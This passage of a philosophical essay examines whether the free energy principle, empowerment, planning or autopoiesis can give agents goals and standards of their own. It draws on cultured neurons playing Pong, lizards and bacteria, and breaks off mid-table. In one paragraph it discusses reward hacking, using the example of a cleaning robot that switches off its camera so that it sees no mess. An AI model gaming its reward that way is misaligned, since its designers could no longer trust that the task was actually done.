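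Hitting the ball was the experimenters' goal, which the paper describes as "externally defined". Their hypothesis implies that the same cells would have learned to miss if hits had triggered the random pulses instead. If the cells had any tendency of their own, it was to avoid unpredictable stimulation, and the experimenters used it much as a dog trainer uses hunger. But hunger also helps keep a dog alive when the trainer is away, whereas the cells' survival depended on an incubator and regular changes of nutrient liquid, which they received however badly they played.

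Critics objected mainly to how the paper described its findings. Thirty scientists signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widespread negative reaction among scientists. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had meant "sentience" in a deliberately modest sense, which the original paper defines as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. They also acknowledged leaving out some earlier work and suggested that papers like theirs include glossaries. Their definition of sentience doesn't require the cells to feel or want anything, so it leaves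 open whether the cells had a goal.

### Bodies that can fail

The cells had nothing to lose by missing the ball. In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) think that an agent gets drives of its own from having something to lose. They set out two conditions, named after ideas of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The agent must be part of its environment, so that events can damage its sensors, its limbs or the system that makes its decisions. It must also tend to drift, unless it acts to prevent this, towards terminal states such as death, which no action can get it out of. From these conditions they derive a homeostatic drive to avoid terminal states, and from that a drive to gain control over the future.

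Empowerment measures an agent's control as the maximum information that its actions can carry about what happens next. If four actions reliably lead to four different places, empowerment is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. If they lead to only two places, it is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. In a terminal state, such as death, every action has the same result, so empowerment is zero by definition. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid death even without a P* that favours staying alive.

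Which behaviour maximises empowerment depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A hibernating dormouse has almost no control over the next hour, so a dormouse that maximised empowerment hour by hour would not hibernate and might starve in winter. Christov-Moore and colleagues make the same point about sleep. They don't say how far ahead an agent should look, so a designer or evolution would have to set this.

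The derivation of the homeostatic drive has a larger gap. An agent that drifts towards death must act to survive, but it doesn't follow that it will. A robot in a leaking boat could stay afloat by bailing. But if its P* favours watching fish, it will do that until the boat sinks, unless it also prefers to stay afloat or expects to see more fish if it does. Christov-Moore and colleagues fill this gap with Spinoza's idea that each thing strives to persist, which assumes the drive they set out to derive. Selection could also fill it, since robots that bail last longer, but then the preference again comes from evolution.

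They also propose that care for others may grow out of shared vulnerability. An agent that has learned to predict damage to its own body could use the same model to understand another's needs, and helping others could extend what it preserves beyond its own death. But they acknowledge that an agent can also gain empowerment by forcing others to serve it. They present the paper as a proposal for a research programme, and it contains no simulation or proof of either drive.

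Kiefer, a co-author of that paper, looks for the source of motivation in entropy. According to the paper on intrinsic motivation, variety within constraints is the theme shared by active inference, empowerment and maximum occupancy. For instance, an agent that maximises occupancy eats so that it can keep exploring, and avoids death because death ends all variety.

This reverses the usual view that animals explore to find food, but variety alone doesn't determine what an agent prefers. The earlier lizard can go to a rock, a wall or a burrow. If it maximised only the entropy of where it goes, it would choose each place a third of the time. It favours the rock only when its utilities count as well, and those have to come from somewhere else.

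In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) asks whether artificial agents can have motivation of their own. Kiefer uses "deep" alignment to mean a match in the structure of motivation, enough to justify confidence that an agent values anything at all. Kiefer argues that in a living thing, random fluctuations at small scales contribute to what the whole organism does, and its thinking can't be separated from its physics. Digital computers work by suppressing such fluctuations, so on this view a simulated agent follows rules imposed from outside and has no desires of its own. Giving it a homeostatic objective would not help, because it would still run inside a fixed program. People, by contrast, can alter some of their own set points, for example by changing their habits.

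Kiefer thinks this explains reward hacking, in which an agent maximises its reward in a way its designer didn't intend. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its camera. It might also consider changing its reward function, but it could judge the change only by its current one.

Kiefer's description of computer hardware is right, but the claim that desire requires physical fluctuations is a philosophical thesis. Kiefer supports it mainly with analogies and studies of self-organisation, and no experiment in the paper tests it. Reward hacking is weak evidence for it, because a simpler explanation is that the designer rewarded the robot for not seeing mess when the aim was to have no mess. Kiefer also grants that people with addictions do something similar, although their brains are the right kind of hardware. One of the paper's main analogies, a fire that spreads by its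 own energy, illustrates activity from within but not purpose, and Kiefer agrees that a fire has no purposive intelligence.

Kiefer suggests more tentatively that such systems' openness to change may be enough for moral agency to begin. According to the paper, the right hardware would make an agent capable of valuing something, but people would still have to instil particular values in it, through its design or through something like culture and education.

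## Does minimising free energy give an agent standards it can fail to meet?

A thermometer that reads 15 degrees in a room at 20 is wrong because people made it to measure temperature. Nobody made a lizard to tell sun from shade, so if a lizard mistakes one for the other, the standard that makes this an error must come from somewhere else. Hohwy thinks it comes from the free energy principle. He argued in 2021 that what a self-organising system does over time is also what it should do, and that this requires no teacher, designer or history of natural selection. His later book, *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, builds on that argument with some changes of emphasis.

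### What a system cannot look up

Hohwy starts from Friston's remark that "a system cannot know whether its sensations are surprising". Surprisal depends on a model of which sensations are typical. To find out directly what is typical for it, an animal would have to survey countless copies of itself in every state it could be in. It can observe only its own life, yet if it survives, it mostly keeps to the sensations that are typical of it.

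A teacher could label examples for the animal, marking this warmth as expected and that cold as unexpected, but this wouldn't explain how anything first came to tell correct from incorrect, because the teacher would already know how to apply the labels. The animal would also receive the labels through its senses, as further sensations to assess. Hohwy therefore wants an account of self-supervised learning, in which a system relies only on its senses and its own model.

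One could instead suppose that the animal is wired so that certain inputs cause it to react as if surprised. Hohwy objects that this removes the difference between what a system would do and what it should do. Suppose a system has always responded to dogs with the inference "dog", and one day it responds in the same way to a sheep. We want to call this a mistake, but perhaps its concept was "dog or sheep" all along and it had never met a sheep before, in which case it is right. Its past behaviour is consistent with either concept. Inspecting the wiring doesn't show which concept it has, since the wiring produces "dog" in response to this sheep either way.

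Hohwy raises the same doubt about bodily set points. An animal that always slows down when its heart rate reaches 150 seems to have a limit of 150. If one day it keeps running at 180, it may have broken its limit, or its limit may always have had an exception for such days.

This is a version of a puzzle Ludwig Wittgenstein raised about rules. We can make any course of action fit a rule by interpreting the rule suitably. In Saul Kripke's illustration, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both rules. Her disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle which rule she meant, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Hohwy adds that the complete class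 theorem raises a similar problem for decisions, since a theorist can excuse an odd choice by attributing a new prior to the agent.

### Approaching an unknown answer

Hohwy takes the exact Bayesian posterior as the standard for a belief, because it weights the evidence and the prior properly. The system doesn't know this posterior, but it can revise a trial belief to lower free energy. Surprisal is fixed while the sensation stays the same, so any revision that lowers free energy brings the belief closer to the posterior.

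The animal in the first section did this when it felt warm and raised the probability it gave to being in the sun from 0.5 to 0.818. It could reach the new value by trial and error, keeping each change that lowered its free energy, without applying Bayes' rule or knowing the answer. Hohwy thinks it need not even calculate with probabilities, as long as its internal states come to resemble those of a system that does.

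A sceptic can reply that "minimise free energy" is itself a rule, and ask why the animal follows it and not a deviant version. Hohwy answers that following this rule is the same thing as existing. He relies on the argument from persistence, which holds that a self-organising system is one that keeps to states of low surprisal. Wittgenstein wrote that when his justifications run out, he is inclined to say "This is simply what I do". Hohwy takes this remark to express what it is for such a system to exist.

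A system can still make mistakes, because its free energy only has to fall on average. When it mistakes a sheep for a dog, its belief departs from the exact posterior, and in stable conditions looking again should correct it. Hohwy does not specify how long this may take. He also leaves open whether meeting the standard makes a belief true, since an animal can reason correctly from a bad model.

### Functions with a history

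Teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain meaning by biological function, treats the sheep case differently. In the philosopher Ruth Millikan's version, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped produce later ones. Similarly, if a detector exists because its ancestors responded usefully to dogs, it malfunctions when it responds to a sheep, even if it does so every time.

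Hohwy rejects this approach. He does not want to say that systems reduce surprise in order to survive, because the theory would then have to assume the goal of survival. He also does not want to treat reducing surprise as an evolved ability, because some self-organising systems might then exist without it. He holds the same position in the book, where self-evidencing is part of the analysis of existence, so it can't be something that only some organisms evolved.

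The two accounts may be harder to separate than he suggests. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, argue that any system that meets the conditions for the principle also has functions in Millikan's sense. They divide the life of a bacterium, for example, into stages. When the bacterium returns to an earlier state, the old stage causes the new one to resemble it, so they count the new stage as a copy. The bacterium's effects on the surrounding water help explain why it stays within its usual states, and so why the later stages exist. Those effects therefore satisfy Millikan's definition of a function.

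Mann and Pain accept a reviewer's complaint that this stretches Millikan's notion almost to breaking point, since lasting from one minute to the next isn't ordinarily reproduction. Their result also concerns the effects of the boundary, so it doesn't establish that an internal state means "dog". But it does allow for failure. They imagine a system that has to move south when danger is to the north, and north when danger is to the south, and they say its general function is to move away from danger. If it once moves towards danger and survives by luck, it has failed to perform that function but still exists.

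*Motivation, counterfactual predictions and constraints* (2022) looks for the standard in present mechanisms instead of their history. It holds that some cognitive mechanisms are normative in themselves, regardless of what observers think, because they constitute what the system does. According to the paper, a prediction obliges an agent to act on it, much as a moral norm obliges an agent to observe it. The person who expects to drink too much tonight, and takes less cash to prevent it, poses a difficulty because nothing obliges them to fulfil that prediction. One could reply that only predictions that guide action are binding, and that this person is guided by a prediction of staying sober. The binding predictions would then be the ones the agent is already set to act on, so there would again be no gap between what the agent would do and what it should do.

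### Which model does the system have?

Hohwy's solution compares a belief with the posterior of the system's model, so we can use it to decide whether the belief is mistaken only once we know which model the system has. The sheep case was meant to put in doubt which model that is.

Suppose the system glimpses a pale shape at dusk, and the evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for a dog, 0.7 for a sheep and 0.1 for a rock. The internal state that we have been calling "dog" assigns a probability of 0.9 to whatever it stands for. If it stands for dogs, the correct probability is 0.2 and the system's error is 1.146 nats. If it stands for dogs or sheep, the correct probability is 0.9 and there is no error, even though nothing physical differs between the two readings.

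A defender can appeal to the evidence for each model. If half the animals the system meets are dogs, which bark, and half are sheep, which bleat, a model that tells them apart by sight can predict every sound with zero surprisal. A model that lumps them together gives each sound a probability of 0.5, so its surprisal is 0.693 nats every time. A system that minimises free energy over the long run therefore has some tendency to separate dogs from sheep. This explains why most creatures don't have concepts like "dog or sheep", but it only identifies the model that would serve the system better, which may not be the one it has. A system that lumps the animals together has a clumsy concept but applies it correctly to the sheep. Hohwy concedes that if such concepts are legitimate and the principle can't accommodate them, his solution is only partial.

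Kripke's point that how someone is disposed to respond doesn't determine how they should respond also applies here. According to Hohwy, the states a system tends to visit define its model. If a system always responds "dog" to sheep at dusk, that response is among its usual states, and it is hard to see what in the model would make it a mistake.

### Can a system fail and go on existing?

An animal could always assign a probability of 0.5 to being in the sun, whatever it feels. Under the model we gave it, its error would be 0.260 nats when it is warm and 0.464 nats when it is cold. If food is equally plentiful in sun and shade, it may still live as long as its neighbours.

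We could say that this animal is failing and exists anyway. But then following the rule isn't the same as existing, and Hohwy can no longer use that claim to answer the sceptic. Or we could say that the animal's real model must be one in which it feels warm 55% of the time in both sun and shade. Under that model 0.5 is the exact posterior, and the animal's free energy when it feels warm is 0.598, the lowest possible. This keeps the link with existence, but it implies that the animal was never in error.

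Hohwy's wording allows an answer between these. If free energy only has to fall on average, an animal could track most things well and stay wrong about one, as most people seem to do. But its belief about the sun then counts as an error because it departs from Bayes' rule, not because it threatens the animal's existence.

The book allows more room for failure. Hohwy writes that self-evidencing agents are wrong some of the time but not always, and that they sometimes accumulate "more error than success". He models rationality on inference to the best explanation and describes decisions as inferences "to the best decision". An agent makes these inferences by trial and error within the limits of its model, which he likens to climbing a hill.

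Someone who climbs a hill in fog by always stepping upwards will reach a summit, though perhaps not the highest one. Similarly, a student who revises by making small changes and keeping those that raise her practice marks might reach 55 and find that no small change helps. A tutor could have got her to 70, but only after some weeks in which her marks fell. She has done what her method allows and still falls short of what an ideal reasoner would have done. This failure is more familiar than a passing mistake about a sheep, because it can last a lifetime. Two students who start with different habits may also settle into different ways of revising. In his 2026 lecture *Self-evidencing agents*, Hohwy mentions such diversity as something the account explains. However, the standard is now what an ideal reasoner would do, and students go on existing without coming near it.

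Hohwy also uses the problem of error to argue that the principle should guide scientists' choice of process theories, and so calls it a regulatory principle. He argues that a process theory that conforms to it can distinguish correct from incorrect inference, while one on which the brain simply decodes its input step by step is not guaranteed to. Williams (2021), in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, replies that if we can describe every self-organising system as minimising free energy, this gives no reason to prefer theories in which the brain's mechanisms actually do so. The evidence for those theories has to come from studying brains.

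Williams uses the example of the Watt governor, a device whose spinning arms rise as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the engine's steam supply. It regulates the engine without any mechanism for Bayesian inference. The example also raises a problem for Hohwy's account of error. If being describable in terms of free energy is enough for a system to infer correctly or incorrectly, then the governor does so, and so does a brain that only decodes its input. If a system also needs the right mechanism, its existence does not guarantee that it has a standard.

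### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained that writers on morals pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Hohwy says he reduces "should" and "would" together to the "is" of existence, rather than reducing "should" to "would". We can set out the reasoning in three lines.

1. The beliefs of a self-organising system approach, over time, the exact Bayesian ones.
2. A system should have the exact Bayesian beliefs.
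3. So what the system does approximates what it should do.

The "should" enters in line 2, and nothing about existence supports it. Hohwy calls Bayes' rule "a paradigm of normativity" and says he is not offering a foundational defence of it. Without line 2, the KL divergence is only a distance that shrinks, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a hollow, and the ball is not making a mistake before it gets there. The argument therefore shows how a causal process with no knowledge of a norm could come to comply with one we already accept, but it does not derive an "ought" from an "is".

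For the definition of a self-organising system to supply line 2, Hohwy needs the free energy rule to be one that a system can break and yet cannot exist without following. We can rank clocks from good to bad using only facts about how well they keep time, because keeping time is what clocks are for. A clock that loses ten minutes a day is a bad clock, but it is still a clock, and perhaps a lizard that reasons badly is a bad self-evidencer in the same way. But if following a rule is the same as existing, the rule works more like the rule that a bishop moves diagonally. Someone who slides a bishop straight along a row has stopped playing chess rather than played it badly.

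Neither kind of standard gives anyone a reason to own a clock or play chess. Similarly, even if existing consists in minimising free energy, that doesn't show that the lizard has any reason to go on existing.

### Judging plans and goals

Hohwy extends his account to action. An animal that expects not to be too cold can rank its plans by how well their likely results match that expectation. A person with the same expectation might put on a coat. This ranking provides a standard for plans, and a lizard that prefers warmth but stays in the shade has done worse by its own preferences.

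This standard also differs from existing. The machine that prefers to be switched off meets the standard perfectly when it ends itself by pressing the switch, and would fail to meet it if it carried on.

The standard does not assess P* either. Bayes' rule specifies how an agent should revise a prior given evidence, but not which prior to start with, and active inference treats costs as part of the priors. One could assess the priors too by comparing the evidence for whole models, which is what Friston and colleagues mean when they call the principle normative. This is reasonable for beliefs, because a model that keeps assigning low probabilities to what happens is usually a poor one.

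Model evidence gives strange results when it is used to judge goals. In the first section, the lizard's model gave it a 0.9 probability of being in the sun, and the woodlouse's gave it 0.1. In a shaded cage where an animal feels warm 20% of the time, the lizard's model has an average surprisal of 1.455 nats and the woodlouse's 0.514. If these models also encode what the animals want, the comparison implies that a caged lizard ought to want what a woodlouse wants. On a sunny rock that feels warm 90% of the time, the averages are 0.345 and 1.210, so the lizard's goals come out better. Used in this way, model evidence measures how easily the surroundings satisfy a goal, and by that standard a prisoner should always learn to like prison.

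Moral standards are even harder to derive from minimising free energy. A poisoner may weigh all the evidence correctly and choose the most effective plan, and so meet the standards for both belief and planning. Hohwy's 2021 argument was about correct inference and was not meant to condemn the poisoner. The book discusses whether self-evidencing is inherently selfish, given its focus on the self. Hohwy concludes that "value and ethics cannot arise inherently from self-evidencing", though he thinks it leaves a place for them, and he emphasises democratic discourse.

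This is an important concession from the person who has argued most directly that the principle yields a "should". Discussion could well improve people's decisions by giving each of them evidence they lack, including evidence about who is being harmed. But a group of poisoners could also pool their evidence. To rule that out, the discussion has to give weight to the victims' interests, which is already a moral requirement.

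### Programs that minimise free energy

The simulated agents in the earlier sections lower their free energy by calculation, so by the Bayesian half of Hohwy's argument they should have a standard of correct belief. It is less clear whether the other half gives them a standard, because most of them do nothing to keep themselves in existence. Hohwy leaves open whether artificial systems that run these algorithms have norms. He worries they may only emulate self-supervision, since a designer may have done the essential work for them, but he allows that some might be truly normative and therefore self-organising.

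Suppose the same program runs on a plugged-in laptop and in a robot that has to find its own charger. Both receive the signal for "warm" but keep their belief at 0.5. Under their shared model it should be 0.818, so each is off by 0.260 nats. The error may harm the robot and won't harm the laptop, but it is the same size in both. The standard for belief therefore comes from the model and Bayes' rule, and doesn't depend on whether the agent has to work to stay in existence.

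An agent's hardware may help determine whether being wrong matters to it. Kiefer thinks that genuine value and agency require hardware of the kind living things have, and sees a tension between this requirement and the growth of computing power. Digital systems become more capable partly by copying knowledge easily and perfectly between machines, which is possible because that knowledge doesn't depend on any particular body. If Kiefer is right, the features that make such a system easy to improve also keep it from caring whether it is right. *The FEP and Artificial Agency* (Kiverstein et al.) describes the unsolved problem as how to build agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals, and being able to be wrong by 0.260 nats does not make a program such an agent.

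## Which systems have goals of their own?

The free energy principle applies to a pendulum as well as to a person, since each keeps returning to a limited range of states. Most people would say only the person has goals. To keep that distinction, a theorist has to add a criterion to the principle. Some theorists say a system has goals if it plans, by modelling what different actions would lead to. Others say it has goals if it continually rebuilds its own parts and would fall apart if it stopped.

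### Tea and the tea drinker

In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) use planning to test whether a system has goals of its own. They build on the biologist Ernst Mayr, who wrote in 1961 that a migrating bird acts with a purpose because it has a program for migrating, whereas a historical process such as evolution cannot act with a purpose. Beni and Friston replace Mayr's program with temporal depth, which is how far a system's model extends into the past and future. They give the most weight to whether the model covers the outcomes of actions the system might take.

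One of Beni and Friston's examples is a cup of tea. Suppose the tea is at 80 degrees in a room at 20, and loses a tenth of the difference every minute. It will be at 74 degrees after one minute and 68.6 after two. They allow that the tea has an end in a thin sense, because it heads for room temperature, but we can predict all of this without attributing any expectations to the cup. A person who wants to drink the tea now, by contrast, expects it to take about four minutes to reach a comfortable 60 degrees. She also expects cold milk to get it there at once, so she goes to the fridge.

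If she finds that there is no milk, her goal is a state she intended but did not reach. The tea can't fall short in this way, because its "goal" is whatever state it ends up in. This is why Beni and Friston hold that people can have goals but the weather can't.

Beni and Friston treat evolution like the weather. Natural selection can be described as reducing surprisal, since species come to fit their surroundings, but it works on organisms that already exist and involves no comparison of mutations before they occur. They also say that a single cell lacks advanced agency, unlike the biologist Michael Levin, who finds goal-directedness at every level from cells upwards. They call the agency of systems that plan "genuine", but say they don't mean that the simpler kinds are counterfeit.

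Beni and Friston also distinguish the tea from the drinker by what determines their next step. They call the tea Markovian, meaning that its next step depends only on its present state, and the drinker non-Markovian, because hers depends on a future she expects. This is less convincing, because her expectation is part of her present state, as they accept when they deny that the future literally causes the past. If we include it in our description of her, her next step depends on her present state just as the tea's does. She differs from the tea because part of her state is a forecast for each action, and changing the forecast changes what she does. For example, she will stay in her chair if we tell her that the milk has run out.

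Beni and Friston write that planners "look as if they" evaluate their options. If looking that way were enough, an observer could attribute foresight to evolution too, as Beni and Friston briefly do for the sake of argument. The test works better if the system must contain forecasts that actually guide it.

### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three grades of behaviour. Reactive behaviour corrects departures from a set point without anticipating anything, as a thermostat does. In sentient behaviour, the agent uses expected free energy, G, to choose between plans by their expected sensory consequences. Intentional behaviour also aims at a particular end state, which may be many steps away. Friston and colleagues suggest that insects might be sentient in this sense and mammals intentional.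 They define these terms by the kind of model involved, so calling an insect "sentient" does not imply that it feels anything.

An intentional agent works backwards from where it wants to end up. Suppose a lizard is in a dark chamber with two tunnels. The left one leads to a dead end, and the right one leads through two more dark chambers to a sunny rock, three moves away. If the lizard looks only one move ahead, it expects darkness either way, so both tunnels have the same G and it takes each with probability 0.5.

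The intentional lizard finds its way by working backward from the rock, so it doesn't have to compare every possible sequence of moves. It lists the places one move from the rock, then those two moves away, and continues until the list includes the chamber it is in. On the shortest route, its next stop must be two moves from the rock. The dead end is not, so the lizard adds a penalty, H, to the plan of going there. The probability of a plan is now proportional to exp(−G − H). With a penalty of 4.605 nats, the probability of entering the dead end falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

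Friston and colleagues simulated the DishBrain experiment, in which cultured neurons played Pong. Their simulated agent saw 30 pixels, had to learn that it controlled the paddle, and received random input whenever it missed the ball. Without an intended end state, it learned to play fluently on a court of five by six units but struggled on one of eight by four. When the researchers gave it intended states, those in which the paddle meets the ball, it mastered the harder court in under three minutes of simulated play. They conclude that the real cultures may show sentient behaviour but not intentional behaviour.

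This is weak evidence that the cultures plan. The researchers built planning into the simulated agent from the start, so its success shows only that a planner could learn to play Pong in these conditions. If regular pulses simply stabilise the connections between neurons, as the original experimenters thought possible, the cultures might be reactive.

The grades are also a poor guide to whose goal an agent pursues. Friston and colleagues note that researchers usually fix the intended states by hand, although some agents can learn them. A driverless taxi that works backwards from its passenger's address would count as intentional, but they say a baby would not, because it has no precise model of the hidden states behind its sensations. Yet most people would say a hungry baby wants something, and many would doubt that the taxi does.

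### Networks that make themselves

Enactivists, who explain the mind through the organisation of living things, would point out that the baby's body is constantly remaking itself and the taxi isn't. They start from autopoiesis, or self-production, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced for the way living things are organised. In *Laying down a forking path* (2022), Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer set out its two requirements. The parts of an autopoietic system, such as a living cell, must keep regenerating the network of processes that produces them, and the network must mark itself off from its surroundings as a unit.

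A crystal that forms in a solution organises itself, keeps its shape and may last for centuries, but it is not autopoietic, because it doesn't go on producing the processes that formed it. Di Paolo and colleagues criticise Friston's 2013 paper, which connects the free energy principle with autopoiesis, for relying only on properties that the crystal also has.

Enactivists add the idea of precariousness. A network of processes is precarious if each process would run down without support from the others. Enactivists call a system autonomous if it is precarious and every process in it depends on at least one other and supports at least one other.

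Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, thinks that this definition is still too broad. In the water cycle, evaporation feeds the clouds, clouds produce rain, and rain refills the lakes from which water evaporates. Each process would eventually stop without the others, but few people now think that the water cycle has goals. Nave argues that the definition neglects the structures that processes need, and turns to closure of constraints, an idea that Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Maël Montévil developed in theoretical biology.

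A constraint is something that channels a flow of energy and stays the same while it does so. The cylinder of a steam engine is a constraint because it confines hot steam so that the steam pushes a piston instead of dispersing. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. But enzymes eventually wear out, and the cell has to build new ones using ribosomes, which also need replacing. A system has closure of constraints when every constraint on its internal processes depends on other constraints in the system and helps to maintain them.

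Nave imagines a machine that comes close to closure. An automatic digger cuts a channel in poor soil, water runs down the channel and turns a wheel, and the wheel powers the digger. The channel keeps collapsing, so it depends on the digging it makes possible. But the digger and the wheel would still be there if the water stopped. Closure fails because the system doesn't have to maintain these two constraints for them to persist.

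### The power cut

Nave's main contrast is between a bacterium and the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre monitors millions of sensors and keeps the grid at 400 kilovolts. It forecasts surges in demand and losses of wind and solar power, and acts before they happen. It even depends to some extent on its own success, because a long enough blackout would exhaust its backup generators and shut it down.

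If the power came back a week later, however, the control centre could carry on as before, because its transistors and copper wires would still be intact. A cell's parts, by contrast, break down without the activity they support. Suppose, using invented figures, that a starved bacterium loses a tenth of its remaining enzymes every hour and needs at least a fifth of the original number to use food at all. Food would save it after 15 hours, when it still has 21% of them, but not after 16, when it has 19%.

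Nave also thinks that organisms are active in a way that machines are not. An engine stops when it runs out of fuel, whereas a starving animal breaks down its own muscle for energy to stay alive. Nave's 2025 book *A Drive to Survive* develops the criticism of the principle. According to MIT Learn's summary (2026), the book argues that organisms are inherently unstable, not merely complex.

Nave draws the contrast a little too sharply. Some bacteria form spores that shut down almost completely and revive years later, and laboratories freeze-dry bacteria and revive them with water and nutrients. These cells survive a near-total halt in metabolism much as the control centre survives a power cut. Nave mentions dormant organisms as a borderline case. Copper wires also corrode, though more slowly than enzymes break down, so how long the parts last is not enough to distinguish the control centre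 from a bacterium. A stronger point in Nave's favour is that engineers have to replace the control centre's wires, while a bacterium makes its own enzymes.

### Convenience or animism

Nave uses the contrast to pose a dilemma for anyone who bases goals on minimising free energy. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby held that a pendulum coming to rest "selects" its resting position, and that an adapting animal differs only in having more complicated ways of returning to stability. If a goal is the stable state to which a system returns, then every stable system has a goal, including the pendulum. Nave calls this a mathematically motivated animism. The alternative is to treat talk of goals as a convenient way of describing systems too complicated to follow in detail, in which case a person's goals are also only a convenient description.

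Nave argues that a machine's purposes can depend on what people want from it only if people have purposes of their own, and that those purposes need an explanation that doesn't appeal to another observer.

Planning seems to offer a way out of the dilemma. The control centre has forecasts that guide what it does and a pendulum doesn't, and this difference is real however we describe the two systems. A defender of Beni and Friston can therefore attribute goals to some stable systems and not others. But the control centre would then have goals, which Nave denies. On Nave's view, we call 400 kilovolts a goal because the system reliably achieves it and we want it to. Better forecasts would not make the outcome matter to the control centre.

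Closure of constraints is supposed to explain how something can matter to a bacterium. Nave's example is *E. coli*, which cannot exist in a concentrated solution of ethanol. Nave holds that the bacterium ought to avoid ethanol because of how it maintains itself, not because we project that norm onto it. If engineers alter the cell so that it can live on ethanol, the norm no longer applies.

This "ought" is conditional on the cell's continuing to exist. A candle flame needs oxygen in the same sense, but we don't say that a flame ought to have oxygen. Nave can answer that a cell's membrane and enzymes secure the conditions the cell needs to exist, whereas a flame does nothing to secure the conditions it needs to burn. This is a good reason to say that a cell's activities can succeed or fail, but it doesn't show that the cell has a reason to carry on. Nave says that a bacterium probably can't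 care whether it succeeds, but claims that it has something it could, in principle, learn to care about.

Self-production also directly supplies only one goal, to keep producing oneself, which Nave says is the one norm an organism can never lose. A salmon that dies at its spawning ground does badly by this norm, even though it has behaved as salmon normally do. Nave suggests that evolution, learning and social life could build more elaborate aims, such as dancing a tango or climbing a mountain, from the aim of survival. This is a plausible account of how those aims arose, but it means that their content comes from these other processes as well as from metabolism.

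*Double book symposium* (2026), the announcement of an event scheduled for 12 May, presents Nave's book and Hohwy's *The Self-Evidencing Agent* as opposite answers to whether the free energy principle can help us understand what kind of beings we are. But both philosophers look for norms in what it takes to exist. For Hohwy, a self-organising system exists by keeping its free energy down, which made it hard to explain how a system could break that rule and survive. Nave's account has less trouble with this, because a bacterium that swims towards ethanol is undermining the processes that rebuild it, and so is already doing badly while it is still alive.

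### Lives that do not settle down

Di Paolo and colleagues have another reason to doubt that the free energy principle can specify what living things aim at. Many versions of the principle assume a steady state, but enactivists hold that lives are historical. In their view, what a creature can do changes as it lives, and so do the variables and laws a scientist would need to describe it.

Suppose a woman learns to drive at 20 and then drives for an hour a day until she dies at 80. She spends 3.1% of her life driving, but the share is zero for the first 20 years and 4.2% for the next 60, so the lifetime figure is wrong for every day she lives. Nobody could have worked out that figure from her behaviour before her first lesson. If we inferred her goals from her usual states, we would also miss her goal of learning to drive.

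The argument extends to adaptivity, which enactivists consider essential to agency. Adaptivity is a system's capacity to regulate itself and its relation to its surroundings before it reaches the limits of what it can survive. It allows things to go better or worse for a living system, whereas self-production alone only distinguishes being alive from being dead. Di Paolo and colleagues say that an adaptive act has to change the conditions that govern the system, for example by altering its constraints or its connections to other things. They conclude that adaptivity contradicts the assumption of a steady state.

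This is too strong for routine cases. A lizard that moves into the sun when it gets cold changes its connection with its surroundings, but a modeller can include its location as another variable, and the joint distribution of location and temperature may stay constant for years. Di Paolo and colleagues consider a similar reply and accept that it could cover some switches between familiar activities. Their objection is much stronger when a new activity appears. A child who has only crawled has no walking pattern to switch to, and a model fitted to crawling can learn to track walking only once the child has begun to walk.

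Bogotá replies in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?* that the version of the principle based on paths needs no steady state. This answers the objection to constant probabilities, but it is less clear that it deals with novelty, because a modeller who assigns probabilities to paths must still know which variables the paths run through.

More broadly, Bogotá proposes that the two approaches can work together, with enactivism explaining what living and thinking are and the free energy principle helping to model them. The modeller then needs enactivism to decide where to apply the mathematics, so the principle does not itself determine which systems have goals. To show why this guidance would help, Bogotá describes a dispute over a model of two pendulums joined by a beam. Kirchhoff and others treated the beam as the Markov blanket between the pendulums. Critics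 asked why the blanket should not be the atoms on the surface of each pendulum, and nothing about the pendulums determines which choice is right. A cell, by contrast, produces its own membrane, though Di Paolo and colleagues warn against simply equating the membrane with a Markov blanket.

### Habits that keep themselves going

Kirchhoff and Tom Froese reached a similar conclusion earlier. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, they worried that the free energy principle would imply that minds exist almost everywhere, and proposed using enactive ideas to restrict the principle. Julian Kiverstein applied those ideas to perception and action as well as metabolism. He argued that patterns of engagement with the world can also be precarious and mutually supporting, and that they become so by minimising free energy.

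Enactivists use the term sensorimotor autonomy for self-sustaining patterns such as the habit of cycling to work. Each ride keeps the cyclist fit and familiar with the route, which makes the next ride easier, and after a year without riding the habit fades. While the habit lasts, it has its own standards, by which a wobble on a bend is a mistake. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese consider sensorimotor autonomy a possible basis for artificial agents with their own values and goals. They also think it is too early to declare enactivism and the free energy principle incompatible.

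This would allow for agents without a metabolism. A robot might qualify if its learned connections weakened without use, but not if it stored its way of walking in a file, which would stay intact even if the robot stopped walking. Nave would object that the robot's motors and chips don't depend on its walking, so the robot as a whole still lacks closure of constraints.

It is also unclear whose goal such a habit serves. Nail-biting can sustain itself in much the same way as cycling, yet many people who bite their nails want to stop. A self-sustaining habit can therefore conflict with what the agent wants.

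### A planning robot and a bacterium

Applying both tests to a list of systems shows the disagreement most clearly. The robot in the table has a battery and plans how to reach its charger. The bacterium finds food by comparing the current concentration of food around it with that of a few seconds ago, and changing direction more often when the concentration has fallen. It does not compare the places it might go.

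| System | Does it compare the outcomes of possible actions? | Does it rebuild the parts it works with? |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | no |
| Water cycle | no | no |
| Grid control centre | yes | no |
| Planning robot | yes | no |
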